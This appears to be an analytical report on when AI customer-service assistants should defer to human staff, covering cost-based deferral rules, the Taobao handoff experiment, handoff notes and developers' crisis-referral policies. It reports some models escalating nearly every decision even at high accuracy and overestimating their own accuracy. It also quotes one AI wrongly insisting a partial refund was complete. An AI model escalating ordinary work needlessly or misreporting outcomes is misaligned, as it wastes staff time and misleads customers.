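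The second theorem concerns an assistant whose estimates are always off by the same amount, μ. If it overestimates by five points, it reaches the 0.9 threshold when the true figure is only 0.85, so it answers some questions it should have handed off. If it underestimates by five points, it hands off everything up to 0.95 and wastes employees' time. The average cost rises as μ moves away from zero. A small bias does little harm, though, because it changes only close calls, where both options cost nearly the same. If cases are spread evenly around the threshold, a bias of ten points adds about four times as much to the average cost as a bias of five.

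### From rejection to deferral

Chow stated the rule in 1970 for programs that classify items and may decline to classify some of them. As Mozannar and Sontag (2020) summarize it in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, if a mistake has a penalty of 1 and declining has a penalty of c, the program should classify an item only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the program doesn't need an exact probability. When c is 0.2, it only needs to determine whether the probability that its answer is correct is above 0.8, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An airline's estimates therefore need to be accurate only near the threshold.

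*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same threshold to score tests. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so a model gains by answering only if its confidence is above t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points. This matches the baggage example, because a wrong answer scores ten points less than a right one and declining scores one point less.

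These versions assume that the penalty for declining is always the same. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called the result *learning to defer*. In their example, a program that looks for melanoma does badly on a type without pigment, so it passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing that type, the program should make the diagnosis itself despite its uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that the model should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the penalty for asking.

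In the airline example, if an employee is right with probability p<sub>h</sub>, the threshold falls to p<sub>h</sub> − c<sub>l</sub>/c<sub>w</sub>. If employees get the baggage rules right 95 percent of the time, the assistant should hand off when its own chance of being right is below 0.85, instead of 0.9. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju can leave out the employee's chance of error because they treat the human's decision as the correct answer.

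Mozannar and Sontag train the model and its deferral rule together by treating "defer" as one more label the model can output. A model with limited capacity can then specialize in the cases the expert handles badly, whereas one trained without accounting for the expert may end up mediocre at everything. Their general formula allows any penalty for answering or deferring, and both penalties can vary from case to case. It can therefore penalize even a correct answer, although most of their analysis counts only errors.

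### Why a certain answer never leads to a handoff

If p = 1, then (1 − p)c<sub>w</sub> is zero, which is never greater than the cost of a handoff. Increasing c<sub>w</sub> does not help, since even with a threshold of 0.999 the rule keeps every passenger whose answer is certain. Better models make the problem worse, because the rule hands off fewer people as p rises, while just as many passengers are grieving or want someone to reopen a file.

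One could instead count an answer as wrong whenever it leaves the person in need of a human. That would lower p for the right passengers, but it would also combine two failures that have different remedies. A better baggage database makes the assistant less likely to misquote a limit, but it doesn't help a grieving passenger. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) keeps two scores separate for a similar reason. A model may need to decline because its answer is probably wrong or because the question has no answer, and neither score alone is enough to decide.

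### Adding the cost of an unmet need

The following extension is this reference's own, and nobody has tested it. Let q be the probability that the person needs a human, c<sub>n</sub> the cost of leaving that need unmet, and r the share of that cost that a handoff would remove. Answering then costs (1 − p)c<sub>w</sub> + q·c<sub>n</sub> on average. Handing off costs c<sub>l</sub> + q(1 − r)c<sub>n</sub>, on the assumption that the employee corrects any wrong answer but meets only part of the need. The assistant should hand off when answering costs more, which is when

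(1 − p)c<sub>w</sub> + q·r·c<sub>n</sub> > c<sub>l</sub>.

If nobody needs a person, q is zero and the rule reduces to the old one. The assistant can still hand off when the answer is certain, if q·r·c<sub>n</sub> is larger than c<sub>l</sub>.

In the grieving passenger example, a correct answer is almost assured (p = 0.99), the chance that the passenger needs a person is 30 percent, c<sub>n</sub> = 8, and the other costs are the same as before (c<sub>w</sub> = 10, c<sub>l</sub> = 1). Under the old rule, the assistant compares 0.10 with 1 and answers. Under the new rule, if an employee would remove 60 percent of the cost of the unmet need, the left side is 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 8 = 1.54, and the assistant hands off. If the employee would remove only 30 percent, the left side is 0.82 and the assistant answers. The decision changes at r = 0.375.

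The next table applies the rule to all four passengers, keeping p, c<sub>w</sub>, c<sub>l</sub> and c<sub>n</sub> the same. The values of q and r are guesses for illustration.

| Passenger | Who would take over | q | r | Left side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the procedure | Any employee | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.34 | Answer |
| Is grieving | Employee with time to talk | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.54 | Hand off |
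| Is grieving | Hurried employee | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.82 | Answer |
| Is writing for the third time | Employee who can only repeat the limit | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.74 | Answer |
| Is writing for the third time | Complaints manager | 0.8 | 0.6 | 3.94 | Hand off |
| Wants an exception | Employee with no authority | 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | Answer |
| Wants an exception | Baggage manager | 0.9 | 0.8 | 5.86 | Hand off |

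The passenger on their third message almost certainly needs a person, but under the rule the assistant keeps answering if the only employee available can do no more than repeat the compensation limit, because that handoff would not be worth its cost. The airline would do better to replace that employee with the complaints manager, which raises r from 0.1 to 0.6 and saves 3.2 per passenger on average, slightly more than the cost of three handoffs. Some handoffs even have a negative r, for example if an employee makes the grieving passenger repeat the whole story and then quotes the limit.

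Asking the passenger first can cost less than only answering or handing off at once. If the grieving passenger's reply settled whether they needed a person, the airline would pay for a handoff in only 30 percent of such cases. With r = 0.6, the average cost would be 1.33, compared with 1.96 for an immediate handoff and 2.50 for an answer alone. The question is therefore worth asking if it costs the passenger and the airline less than 0.63 in total. With r = 0.3, the limit is 0.45. Both figures are upper limits, because real replies are less conclusive and some people who need a person will decline one.

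### Who sets the cost of an unmet need

Grief is hard to measure in the same units as an employee's time, so the number is easier to discuss as an exchange rate. With c<sub>l</sub> = 1, setting c<sub>n</sub> to 8 means the airline would make up to eight handoffs to meet one such need completely. Managers and employees can argue about whether eight is too few.

Whoever sets the rule also has to decide whose interests count. Horvitz and Paek (2007), in *Complementary computing*, raised this question in a study of Microsoft's internal telephone directory, where callers told an automated system whom they wanted to reach. The basic version of their rule minimizes the caller's time. They also sketched a version that could include frustration with errors, dislike of talking to machines, the operator's pay and the loss of a caller who hangs up. They noted that the rule might follow the preferences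 of the organization running the system. They count a hang-up as a loss to the organization, but the caller may have lost something quite different.

A company can even gain when people give up. In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, Dukes and Zhu (2019) analyze call centers where the first employee can approve only small payouts and customers must go through extra trouble to reach a manager. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an article about this research, explains that the company avoids the additional payout whenever a customer decides the trouble is not worth it. For the passenger who wants more than the treaty limit, the airline's own c<sub>n</sub> could therefore be zero or negative. According to the University of Minnesota, where Zhu works, the hassle also discourages illegitimate claims. That may justify some of the hassle, but it doesn't justify putting obstacles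 in front of someone who has already waited through two broken promises.

The article adds that women, African Americans and Latinos may face more hassle in pursuing a claim, which makes them less likely to pursue one. A company that estimated c<sub>n</sub> from how hard customers push would then undervalue the needs of the people who find it hardest to push.

If the rule is meant to serve the passenger, c<sub>n</sub> has to include the passenger's loss, which does not appear in the airline's accounts. Laws such as California's AB 1609 take the choice away from the company only when a customer asks for an agent.

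### What a queue changes

The rule so far treats c<sub>l</sub>, the cost of a handoff, as fixed, but this cost rises when other people are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed cost with a marginal cost M(b), where b is the number of cases already in the queue. M(b) covers the expert's work and the extra waiting that one more case is likely to cause. In this report's notation, the best threshold becomes 1 − M(b)/c<sub>w</sub>. When the queue is full, the system has to answer, no matter how doubtful the answer is.

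In one of their examples, at most one case leaves the queue in each period, with probability s, and each waiting case costs k per period. If no more cases arrive, adding one to a queue of b increases the total cost of waiting by k(b + 1)/s. If k is 0.02 and s is 0.2, a handoff costs 1.1 when nobody is waiting and 2.0 when nine people are. The grieving passenger, with a left side of 1.54, gets an employee if at most four people are waiting and otherwise stays with the assistant.

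Waiting also lowers r, since some people leave before an employee answers and others are angrier by the time one does. A busy period therefore counts against a handoff twice, through the wait itself and through the lower r. At r = 0.3, the grieving passenger would stay with the assistant even if the rule did not count the wait itself. Horvitz and Paek included the chance that a caller hangs up while waiting in their richer model, and they simulated the effect of the wait itself. Among callers who had eventually asked for an operator, their time-saving rule transferred everyone early when there was no wait, and fewer as the assumed wait grew toward two minutes.

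*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which studies several agents that share one person, recommends coordinating their questions centrally and penalizing each agent for the attention it uses. In its case study, this helped most when the person was rarely available and made little difference when the person answered immediately. The equivalent for the airline is to require a stronger case for every handoff at busy times. But if the airline has too few employees, the rule will also lead to very few handoffs, because the formula takes the staffing level as given and cannot show that it is too low.

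Another difficulty, identified by Saketos and colleagues, is that their system learns whether an answer was right only when it defers. If it overestimates its accuracy on some kind of question, it stops deferring those questions and gets no feedback to correct the estimate. Their algorithm therefore uses a pessimistic estimate of its own accuracy until it has enough evidence. An assistant that estimates q from completed handoffs has the same problem. If it estimates that people who write short messages never need a person, it stops transferring them and gets no evidence to the contrary. A cautious version would use a higher q for them until some had talked to an employee.

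### How models choose in practice

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the thresholds at which eight language models escalate decisions. Each model predicted a human decision, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, or which of two films someone would prefer. The prompt usually included a hint about accuracy, for example that 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. The model then saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

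The last column below converts each threshold into the cost ratio for which it would be ideal, using c<sub>w</sub>/c<sub>l</sub> = 1/(1 − threshold).

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error relative to a handoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
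| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A company that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini would unknowingly start treating mistakes as about a fifth as serious. Larger models did not consistently have higher or lower thresholds than smaller ones from the same family. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts did not say how bad a mistake or a handoff would be. A threshold over 100 percent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even with perfect accuracy. Such a model would probably hand over both the grieving passenger and the one on the lunch break.

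The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also often wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate from its escalation rate. The estimate was higher than the model's actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66 percent. This measure of confidence is indirect because it assumes that a model responds to its own confidence as it does to a stated figure. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, at 80 percent estimated and 78 percent actual, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments. Correcting a constant bias, the case the second theorem covers, would not help a model that underestimates its accuracy on some tasks and overestimates it on others.

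The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes the ideal threshold 75 percent. They also tried letting the models reason at greater length.

| Share of decisions that matched the ideal rule | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated cost only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
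| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The low scores in the first row are partly unavoidable, since a model cannot follow a cost ratio it hasn't been given. The second row is more informative because Qwen3.5-9B was given the ratio and still barely used it. It used the ratio more when it could also reason at length, and fine-tuning on worked cost calculations helped even more.

Other experiments suggest that models use their confidence when deciding whether to answer, but often fail to adjust to stated penalties or thresholds. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, found that GPT-4o declined half of the questions on which its confidence was about 77 percent. When they artificially raised the internal confidence of another model, Gemma 3 27B, it declined far fewer questions. Yet when Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions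 Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised the stated penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100 points, the models they tested hardly declined any more often. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models declined 91 percent of questions when the prompt gave "I abstain" as one of two permitted replies, and 20 percent when it didn't. With that option in the prompt, raising the stated threshold from 50 to 90 percent made almost no difference.

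It therefore seems safer to have the model supply only the estimates and ordinary code apply the rule. Wang, Zhou and colleagues got much better scores from the same models this way. The estimates still have to suit the questions. When Moon calibrated a model's confidence on one set of trivia questions and applied the threshold to another, the result at 75 percent was worse than simply giving the model the option to abstain.

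All of these experiments test whether a model escalates when it is likely to be wrong. They include no grieving customers and no requests that only a manager could grant, so they do not measure how models judge q or r, or what value models implicitly put on c<sub>n</sub>. The closest is a side experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, in which six models predicted whom people would want a self-driving car to save in a fatal accident. Qwen3.5-9B was 61 percent accurate and escalated 68 percent of these dilemmas, although its threshold on the ordinary tasks implies that it should have escalated fewer than half. The hint about accuracy made little difference for most of the models. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju think the models recognized how uncertain such choices are. The models may also have learned that some decisions belong to a person however good the prediction is, but this experiment cannot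 distinguish between the two explanations.

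## The timing of a handoff and the work of the person who takes over

Applying the cost rule requires a figure for r, the share of an unmet need that a handoff would remove. That share depends on when an employee joins the conversation and what the employee does. The best field evidence on both comes from the Taobao experiment, where Wang and colleagues had transcripts of the AI's messages and of the messages employees wrote after taking over.

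### How the experiment worked

Alibaba ran the experiment from August 15 to August 31, 2024, with 647 remote gig workers in customer service. They had about three chats open at a time. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to work with the AI system, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The data contain 680,676 chats, including some from the two weeks before the system started.

Only chats about standardized problems, which Alibaba labeled "AI-eligible," qualified for the AI, and they made up 5.8 percent of the total. Alibaba labeled both groups' chats, so Wang and colleagues could compare eligible chats that began with the AI to eligible chats that went straight to an employee. The AI, a language model, inferred the problem from the order and the chat history, asked follow-up questions and proposed a solution from the company's standard procedures. Employees worked from standard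 procedures too, so reaching one did not necessarily give a customer access to a new remedy.

Two programs monitored the AI's chats. One looked for wording that suggested frustration or another negative emotion. The other tracked whether the customer had changed the request or moved on to a problem outside the AI's categories. If either program detected a high risk of failure, the system transferred the chat to the employee supervising it. The employee could also step in without an alert.

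In eligible chats, the system cut the average duration by about 15 percent but lowered ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The *retrial rate*, the share of customers who contacted the platform again about the same issue within seven days, rose by 2.3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, the rise was 2.5 points and significant, so the AI may have resolved slightly fewer problems than employees did.

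Customers whose chats were not eligible benefited a little. Workers with the AI system switched away from these chats less often, and customers rated them 0.09 points higher than they otherwise would have. Across all chats, neither ratings nor retrials changed significantly, so a company that looked only at overall averages would miss the lower ratings in chats that began with the AI.

### What happened after each kind of handoff

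Wang and colleagues then sorted the AI's chats by how they ended. In a *technical handoff*, the system transferred the chat because the request exceeded the AI's abilities. In an *emotional handoff*, it did so because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful about the service. In the remaining chats, either the supervising employee took over before any alert or the AI finished alone. The researchers matched each chat with a similar one that an employee without the AI system had handled from the start.

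| How the chat ended | Number of chats | Duration | Retrial rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 3,874 | 48% shorter | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |
| Technical handoff | 4,879 | 21% longer | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Supervisor took over before an alert | 1,362 | 10% longer | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.524 |
| Emotional handoff | 954 | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.928 |

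The durations in the table differ from those Wang and colleagues give. They estimated effects on the logarithm of duration and read the coefficients as percentages, which is accurate only for small effects. For chats the AI finished alone, they report that duration fell by 64.6 percent, but their coefficient of −0.646 means it fell by 48 percent, since e<sup>−0.646</sup> is about 0.52.

Employees took over 65 percent of these chats, and most of the handoffs were technical. These capability-based handoffs went well. Customers spent more time in the chat, but gave about the same rating and were no more likely to come back.

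After emotional handoffs, customers came back more often and gave ratings almost a full point lower. Ratings from customers who never reached an employee were lower by about the same amount. Taken at face value, these results mean that bringing in a person at that stage did not improve how customers felt about the service.

Chats that supervisors took over on their own initiative had better results than emotional handoffs. The 9.2-point gap in retrial rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.4-point gap in ratings could easily be, because only 418 chats in the supervisor comparison and 446 in the emotional one were rated, counting both sides of each comparison.

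### Comparing upset customers with calm ones

Randomization supports the overall fall of 0.41 in ratings but not the results for the four groups, because which customers became upset and which chats a supervisor took over were not determined at random. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching chats on the type of problem, the customer's history, the employee's record, and the emotion and urgency in the customer's first message.

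All of these describe the chat before it went wrong. Customers in the emotional group became frustrated later, whereas the comparison group includes many people who stayed calm throughout. Ratings would probably be lower in the emotional group even if employees had handled all of those chats perfectly. The 0.928 therefore combines the effect of a late handoff with the effect of having become upset.

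The same problem probably makes the AI look better than it was in the chats it finished alone. Neither the software nor the supervisor detected a reason to intervene in those chats, while the comparison group includes both smooth and difficult chats. If so, the true gap in ratings could be larger than 0.858, and some of the AI's answers could have been worse even though the retrial rates were equal.

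Retrials are also only a rough measure of whether an answer was correct. In the full data, 43 percent of chats led to another contact within a week. A customer may return after a correct answer to ask where the refund is, or give up after a wrong one. We therefore cannot assume that the AI's answers were as accurate as the employees', or that upset customers had received correct answers.

One transcript shows that a problem that seems emotional can be practical. A customer had paid 653 but was refunded only 598. The AI said it was deeply sorry, then insisted that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The customer asked, "Where is my money?" The employee who took over found a service fee that the customer had left out of the refund request and refunded it, and the customer's mood recovered because the money arrived.

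### Late arrivals and what employees did

Emotional handoffs tended to come late in a chat, after frustration had built up, while technical handoffs and those begun by supervisors came much earlier. Customers in the emotional group had not started out angry, so an assistant that judged mood only from their first messages would have missed them. On a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5, a language model rated the negative emotion in those messages 1.73 on average, slightly below the 1.84 for customers whose chats ended in a technical handoff.

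Wang and colleagues also measured what employees did after taking over. A language model scored three qualities of their messages from 1 to 3 and judged whether the employees had taken the initiative, for example by explaining something before the customer asked.

| Employee's work after taking over | Technical handoff | Supervisor took over before an alert | Emotional handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
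| Messages sent | 10.0 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| Share of the chat's exchanges | 65% | 60% | 43% |
| Seeking information (1 to 3) | 1.57 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| Providing solutions (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.86 | 1.71 |
| Took the initiative | 58% | 57% | 44% |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.69 | 1.71 |

Employees showed upset customers as much empathy as they showed other customers, but did less to find out what was wrong and fix it. This was not much empathy, since a 2 on this scale means a general or templated expression of sympathy. Our passenger, on their third message, could easily reach an employee who apologizes for the inconvenience but doesn't ask about the promised call.

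The researchers suggest that employees stopped trying because they thought these chats were beyond saving, a pattern psychologists call *learned helplessness*. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, says the same in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not measure what employees believed. Some of the figures also have simpler explanations, since an employee who arrives late will have a smaller share of the exchanges however hard they work. The difference in messages is also only about one per chat.

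The AI may also have already proposed the only remedy in the procedures, leaving an employee who followed the same procedures with nothing better to offer. In that case, the airline would gain little by training its staff to try harder and would do better to send upset customers to someone with more authority.

Pay may also matter, because it gave employees a reason to save their effort for chats they expected to go well. They received a fee per chat multiplied by a quality bonus for ineligible chats, but their pay for eligible chats depended on the number of chats, so patience with an angry customer earned them nothing extra. The same pay rule applied to all three kinds of handoff, so it cannot explain the differences between them by itself.

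A company could assign a separate team to supervise the AI and take over its chats. Wang and colleagues expect that such a team would notice trouble sooner, but would also spend its days with frustrated people and gradually lose touch with ordinary service work. Lu says these employees would need extra training, incentives and recognition. The experiment tested only mixed roles, as at Alibaba, where the same employees supervise the AI and handle ordinary chats. With this arrangement, the company keeps the small benefit to its other chats but risks stepping in late.

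Handing off earlier seems sensible, although no one randomly varied the timing. Supervisors may have done better than the alerts partly because they picked chats they could save. An airline's assistant can recognize a third contact or a request for an exception from the passenger's first message of the day, so it doesn't have to wait until the passenger is angry to hand off.

### Would a newer assistant need fewer rescues?

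Language models have improved a great deal since Alibaba built its system in May 2024. A current model might have detected the missing service fee, in which case the customer would not have needed an employee.

Models that write better may also narrow the gap in ratings if, as Wang and colleagues believe, the AI's communication style caused the low ratings in chats it finished alone. But customers may have given the system low ratings because they suspected it was a machine, and better writing would help less with that. The experiment varied neither the writing nor what customers believed they were talking to.

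It also provides little evidence about grief. More than half of the emotional handoffs were about payments, and many of the rest were about promotions or problems after a sale. Customers like these may be happy once a machine fixes the problem.

### When employees get help from an AI

Employees can also use an AI to help them write after they take over. Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas tested this at a subscription meal company, in a field experiment published in *Management Science* in 2026. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, 138 employees received suggested replies, which they could use or ignore. The company gave them the tool at different times, so the researchers could compare employees who had it with those still waiting for it.

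The tool made employees 22 percent faster, and their replies contained more empathy, information and solutions. According to *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, it also raised customer sentiment at the end of a conversation by about 0.45 points on a scale with a maximum of 2. Estimates from other statistical methods ranged from 0.28 to 0.42. New employees gained the most, which is encouraging for companies that hand conversations off to inexperienced staff.

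Sentiment seems to have improved less among customers repeating a complaint. The Harvard Business School AI Institute says it barely improved, but the regression in the appendices implies a gain of about 0.26, compared with 0.41 for customers cancelling a subscription. The estimate for repeat complaints is imprecise, so this difference is uncertain.

One case closely resembles that of our third-time passenger. A customer kept receiving the wrong deliveries. The AI helped an employee trace the errors to a newly opened fulfillment center, and the employee explained this and offered credits. The customer replied that this was "not a solution" and asked how the company planned to fix the underlying problem. The employee was quick and well informed but could not change how the company packed its boxes.

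Zhang and Narayandas suggest that repeat complaints improved less because the AI did not help employees offer more solutions. Their regression does not really support this, because the shortfall for repeat complaints grew from 0.06 to 0.15 when they controlled for the number of empathetic, informative and solution-based messages employees sent, though neither figure was statistically significant. These counts may not capture whether the problem was fixed, since their classifier can label a message that grants store credit as a solution even if the next delivery will also be wrong.

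The experiment also found that after a chatbot had failed, customers who got a very fast reply from an employee suspected they were still talking to a bot, and that a longer delay improved their mood. Handoffs can still happen early, because an employee can join early in a conversation and wait a minute before replying. Spending that minute reading the conversation and the file, then opening with what they found there, would be better than adding an artificial pause.

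The tool also affected employees. Zhang and Narayandas report in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents* that AI improved the mood of employees who worked only on chat but worsened it for those who also worked on other channels. They think the AI gave the second group a new point of comparison for their other work. So an airline whose chat staff also answer the phone should not assume the tool will make those employees more patient with the customers it hands over.

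### What to pass on

An employee who takes over needs to know what has happened without making the passenger repeat it. *Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes sending the whole conversation, the original request, any partial results, the state of the task and the reason for the handoff. This works for a failed task, but in a need-based handoff the task may already be finished. A status such as "claim procedure explained" would then suggest that nothing is left to do, so the reason for the handoff is the most important part of the note.

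*Handoff Debt* (2026) studies coding agents that take over interrupted work from one another. Its example of a structured note separates recorded facts, such as which files have changed, from the previous agent's interpretation of the problem. The note also states what remains uncertain and recommends a next step. The shift-change format in the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* adds anything blocking progress and any policy limits that apply.

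For the passenger on their third message, a note along these lines might look like this.

| Part of the note | Content |
|---|---|
| Reason for the handoff | Third contact, and the passenger wants someone to explain and admit what happened |
| Facts from the records | The airline sent the bag to the wrong city, and no one made the promised call |
| Already told to the passenger | The compensation limit, twice |
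| Assistant's interpretation | The letters were from the passenger's late father, and another standard reply may add to the distress |
| Still unknown | Where the bag is now |
| Limits | Only a manager can approve more than the treaty limit |
| Suggested next step | Acknowledge the missed call, then start a search |

The note should separate facts from interpretation because the assistant may have misread the passenger. If it said only "grieving customer," an employee might offer condolences to someone who wanted to know about the bag. The employee should also get the transcript to check anything that looks wrong, but with three other chats open, they will probably read the note first.

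Several commercial products already pass on this kind of information. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes how Microsoft Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history, Intercom's Fin can add a summary, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the employee in the same email thread as the customer. It points out that none of these features shows whether the employee has understood the case. The employee can easily check by first stating the problem in their own words, so that the passenger can correct them.

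Someone also has to be responsible for the conversation in the meantime. In *CHAP*, the receiving person must accept a handoff before the system reassigns the work. Without a step like this, the assistant could mark the passenger as transferred when no employee knew about them, which is roughly how the airline's promised call never came.

When an assistant needs only a decision, *CHAP* also lets it put a question to a person in the middle of a task and then carry on with the conversation. The airline's assistant could ask a baggage manager whether to reopen the search, and the passenger would get an answer from someone with authority without joining a queue. If nobody responds in time, the agent uses a default answer. Here, a default of "no" would refuse the passenger's request just because the manager was busy, so it would be safer to promise a reply by a stated time. Asking a manager this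 way suits a passenger who wants an exception much better than one who wants to talk to somebody.

### What to say about the wait

People dislike the prospect of a transfer even when starting with a bot would save them time. In the online experiments of *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service* (2025), participants used a chatbot less often than would have minimized their expected time. A major reason was their reluctance to start with an imperfect first stage that might transfer them to an expert. The researchers call this reluctance *gatekeeper aversion*.

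An assistant that makes people try every automated option before it mentions that they can talk to an employee is likely to make this reluctance worse. When the need for a person is clear from the start, the assistant should begin the handoff at once. It can still collect details the employee will need, as long as it explains why and the passenger keeps their place in the queue.

An offer such as "A baggage manager can reopen the search, and the wait is about 25 minutes" gives the passenger enough information to decide whether to accept, unlike "An agent will be with you shortly." The assistant should also say that it is passing on the conversation, so the passenger knows they will not have to start again and can object if they do not want a stranger to read about their father.

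If nobody is free, the assistant can offer an appointment for a call. A specific time and the name of the person who will call are better than a general promise, especially for someone who has already waited for a call that never came. Software can also check whether the call took place and alert a manager if it did not, which would have prevented much of this passenger's grievance.

### Whether to answer first

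An assistant should give most people the correct answer before offering to transfer them to a person, so that they have something useful while they wait. It should always tell them about any deadline before the transfer. The grieving passenger needs to know to file the claim soon, even if the rest of the procedure can wait until they feel able to deal with it.

The passenger writing for the third time has already received the answer twice, so the assistant should not repeat it. It should tell the passenger what the records show and hand the case to the complaints manager.

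For the passenger who wants an exception, the wording matters as much as the order, because the compensation limit on its own sounds like a refusal. The assistant could tell the passenger that the limit is the most they can demand under the treaty, that the airline may choose to pay more, and that it has sent their request to someone who can decide.

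## Referral by assistants with no staff behind them

If the passenger asks ChatGPT or Claude instead of the airline's bot about the lost letters, no employee can take over. The assistant can refer the passenger to someone, encourage them to talk to a person they already know, continue the conversation, or do all three in one reply. A service bot usually stops talking once it hands off.

A handoff uses an employee's time, but a referral takes the developer only one sentence, so c<sub>l</sub> is close to zero and the cost rule gives the odd result that the assistant should refer nearly everyone. The rule leaves out the burden on other people. A grieving passenger who gets a crisis number may feel brushed off, and a needless call takes up a counselor's time. A referral also tends to have a lower r than a handoff to the right person, because the passenger has to make the call and tell the story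 again. They may never do so, and the assistant seldom finds out whether they did.

Grievances and requests for an exception are fairly easy to refer. The assistant can point the passenger to the airline's complaints office and help write the letter asking for a search. Distress is harder to refer, and developers' referral rules mostly deal with it.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents about how their models should behave, with firmer rules for danger to life than for ordinary distress.

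In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer judgment to fixed rules, and they use referral as one example. They argue that if Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, Claude might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person, and might then behave that way elsewhere. They offer this as their present understanding of training and cite no experiment for it. They want Claude to give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

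Claude's guidelines set a rule for situations that involve a risk to human life. Claude should by default refer the person to emergency services or give basic safety information, regardless of instructions from the company deploying it. This fits the guidelines' general principle that rules make most sense when mistakes are so severe that predictability becomes critical.

The default also matters for service bots. An airline could tell a bot built on Claude not to discuss emotionally difficult topics, which Askell and colleagues give as an example of an instruction Claude should simply follow. The bot would then say little about the passenger's father. It would still have to tell the passenger what it could not help with, so they could look elsewhere, and refer a passenger who seemed suicidal.

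The October 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gives the rule on self-harm the highest level of authority, so neither users nor companies building on the model can override it (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant must always advise someone in imminent danger to get immediate help, and it must respond to indirect signs as well as explicit ones. In one example, a user who has lost their job and can't pay the rent asks where to buy something people can use to harm themselves. A reply that expresses sympathy and names some stores answers the question correctly, but OpenAI marks it as a violation.

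The broader rules on mental health have less authority. They tell the assistant to help users feel heard, gently encourage them to seek more support when appropriate, and never change the subject or quit the conversation. OpenAI lists three bad replies to a user who says they might kill themselves. One tells the user to be positive, another changes the subject, and the third begins "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" and then gives a helpline.

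The approved reply also gives a helpline, but it first acknowledges how the user feels and suggests talking to someone they trust. It does not ask a question or offer to keep listening, so a user could still take it as the end of the conversation.

The assistant also leaves it to the user to make contact. When a user reports a stranger lingering outside their home, OpenAI wants the assistant to tell the user to call emergency services. If the assistant instead claims to be contacting the police, OpenAI marks the reply as overstepping.

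According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the Model Spec, in December 2025, added principles for teenagers, including encouragement to involve parents and other trusted adults when there is a credible risk. The notes on that update and the next one, in August 2026, mention no change to the rules for adults in distress.

### Banners and alerts

Both companies also train their models to name crisis services. ChatGPT refers people to the 988 crisis line in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and an international directory elsewhere, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*.

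On Claude.ai, a small model scans each conversation for possible suicidal thoughts or fiction about suicide. If it detects either, a banner shows where the user can call or chat with a trained person, regardless of what Claude writes. The listings come from ThroughLine, which maintains a network of services in more than 170 countries.

Software like this will produce many false alarms because the danger is rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. But only 0.05 percent of messages, or 50 in every 100,000, contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector caught 45 of those 50 and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other messages. It would raise about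 1,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 23 would be correct.

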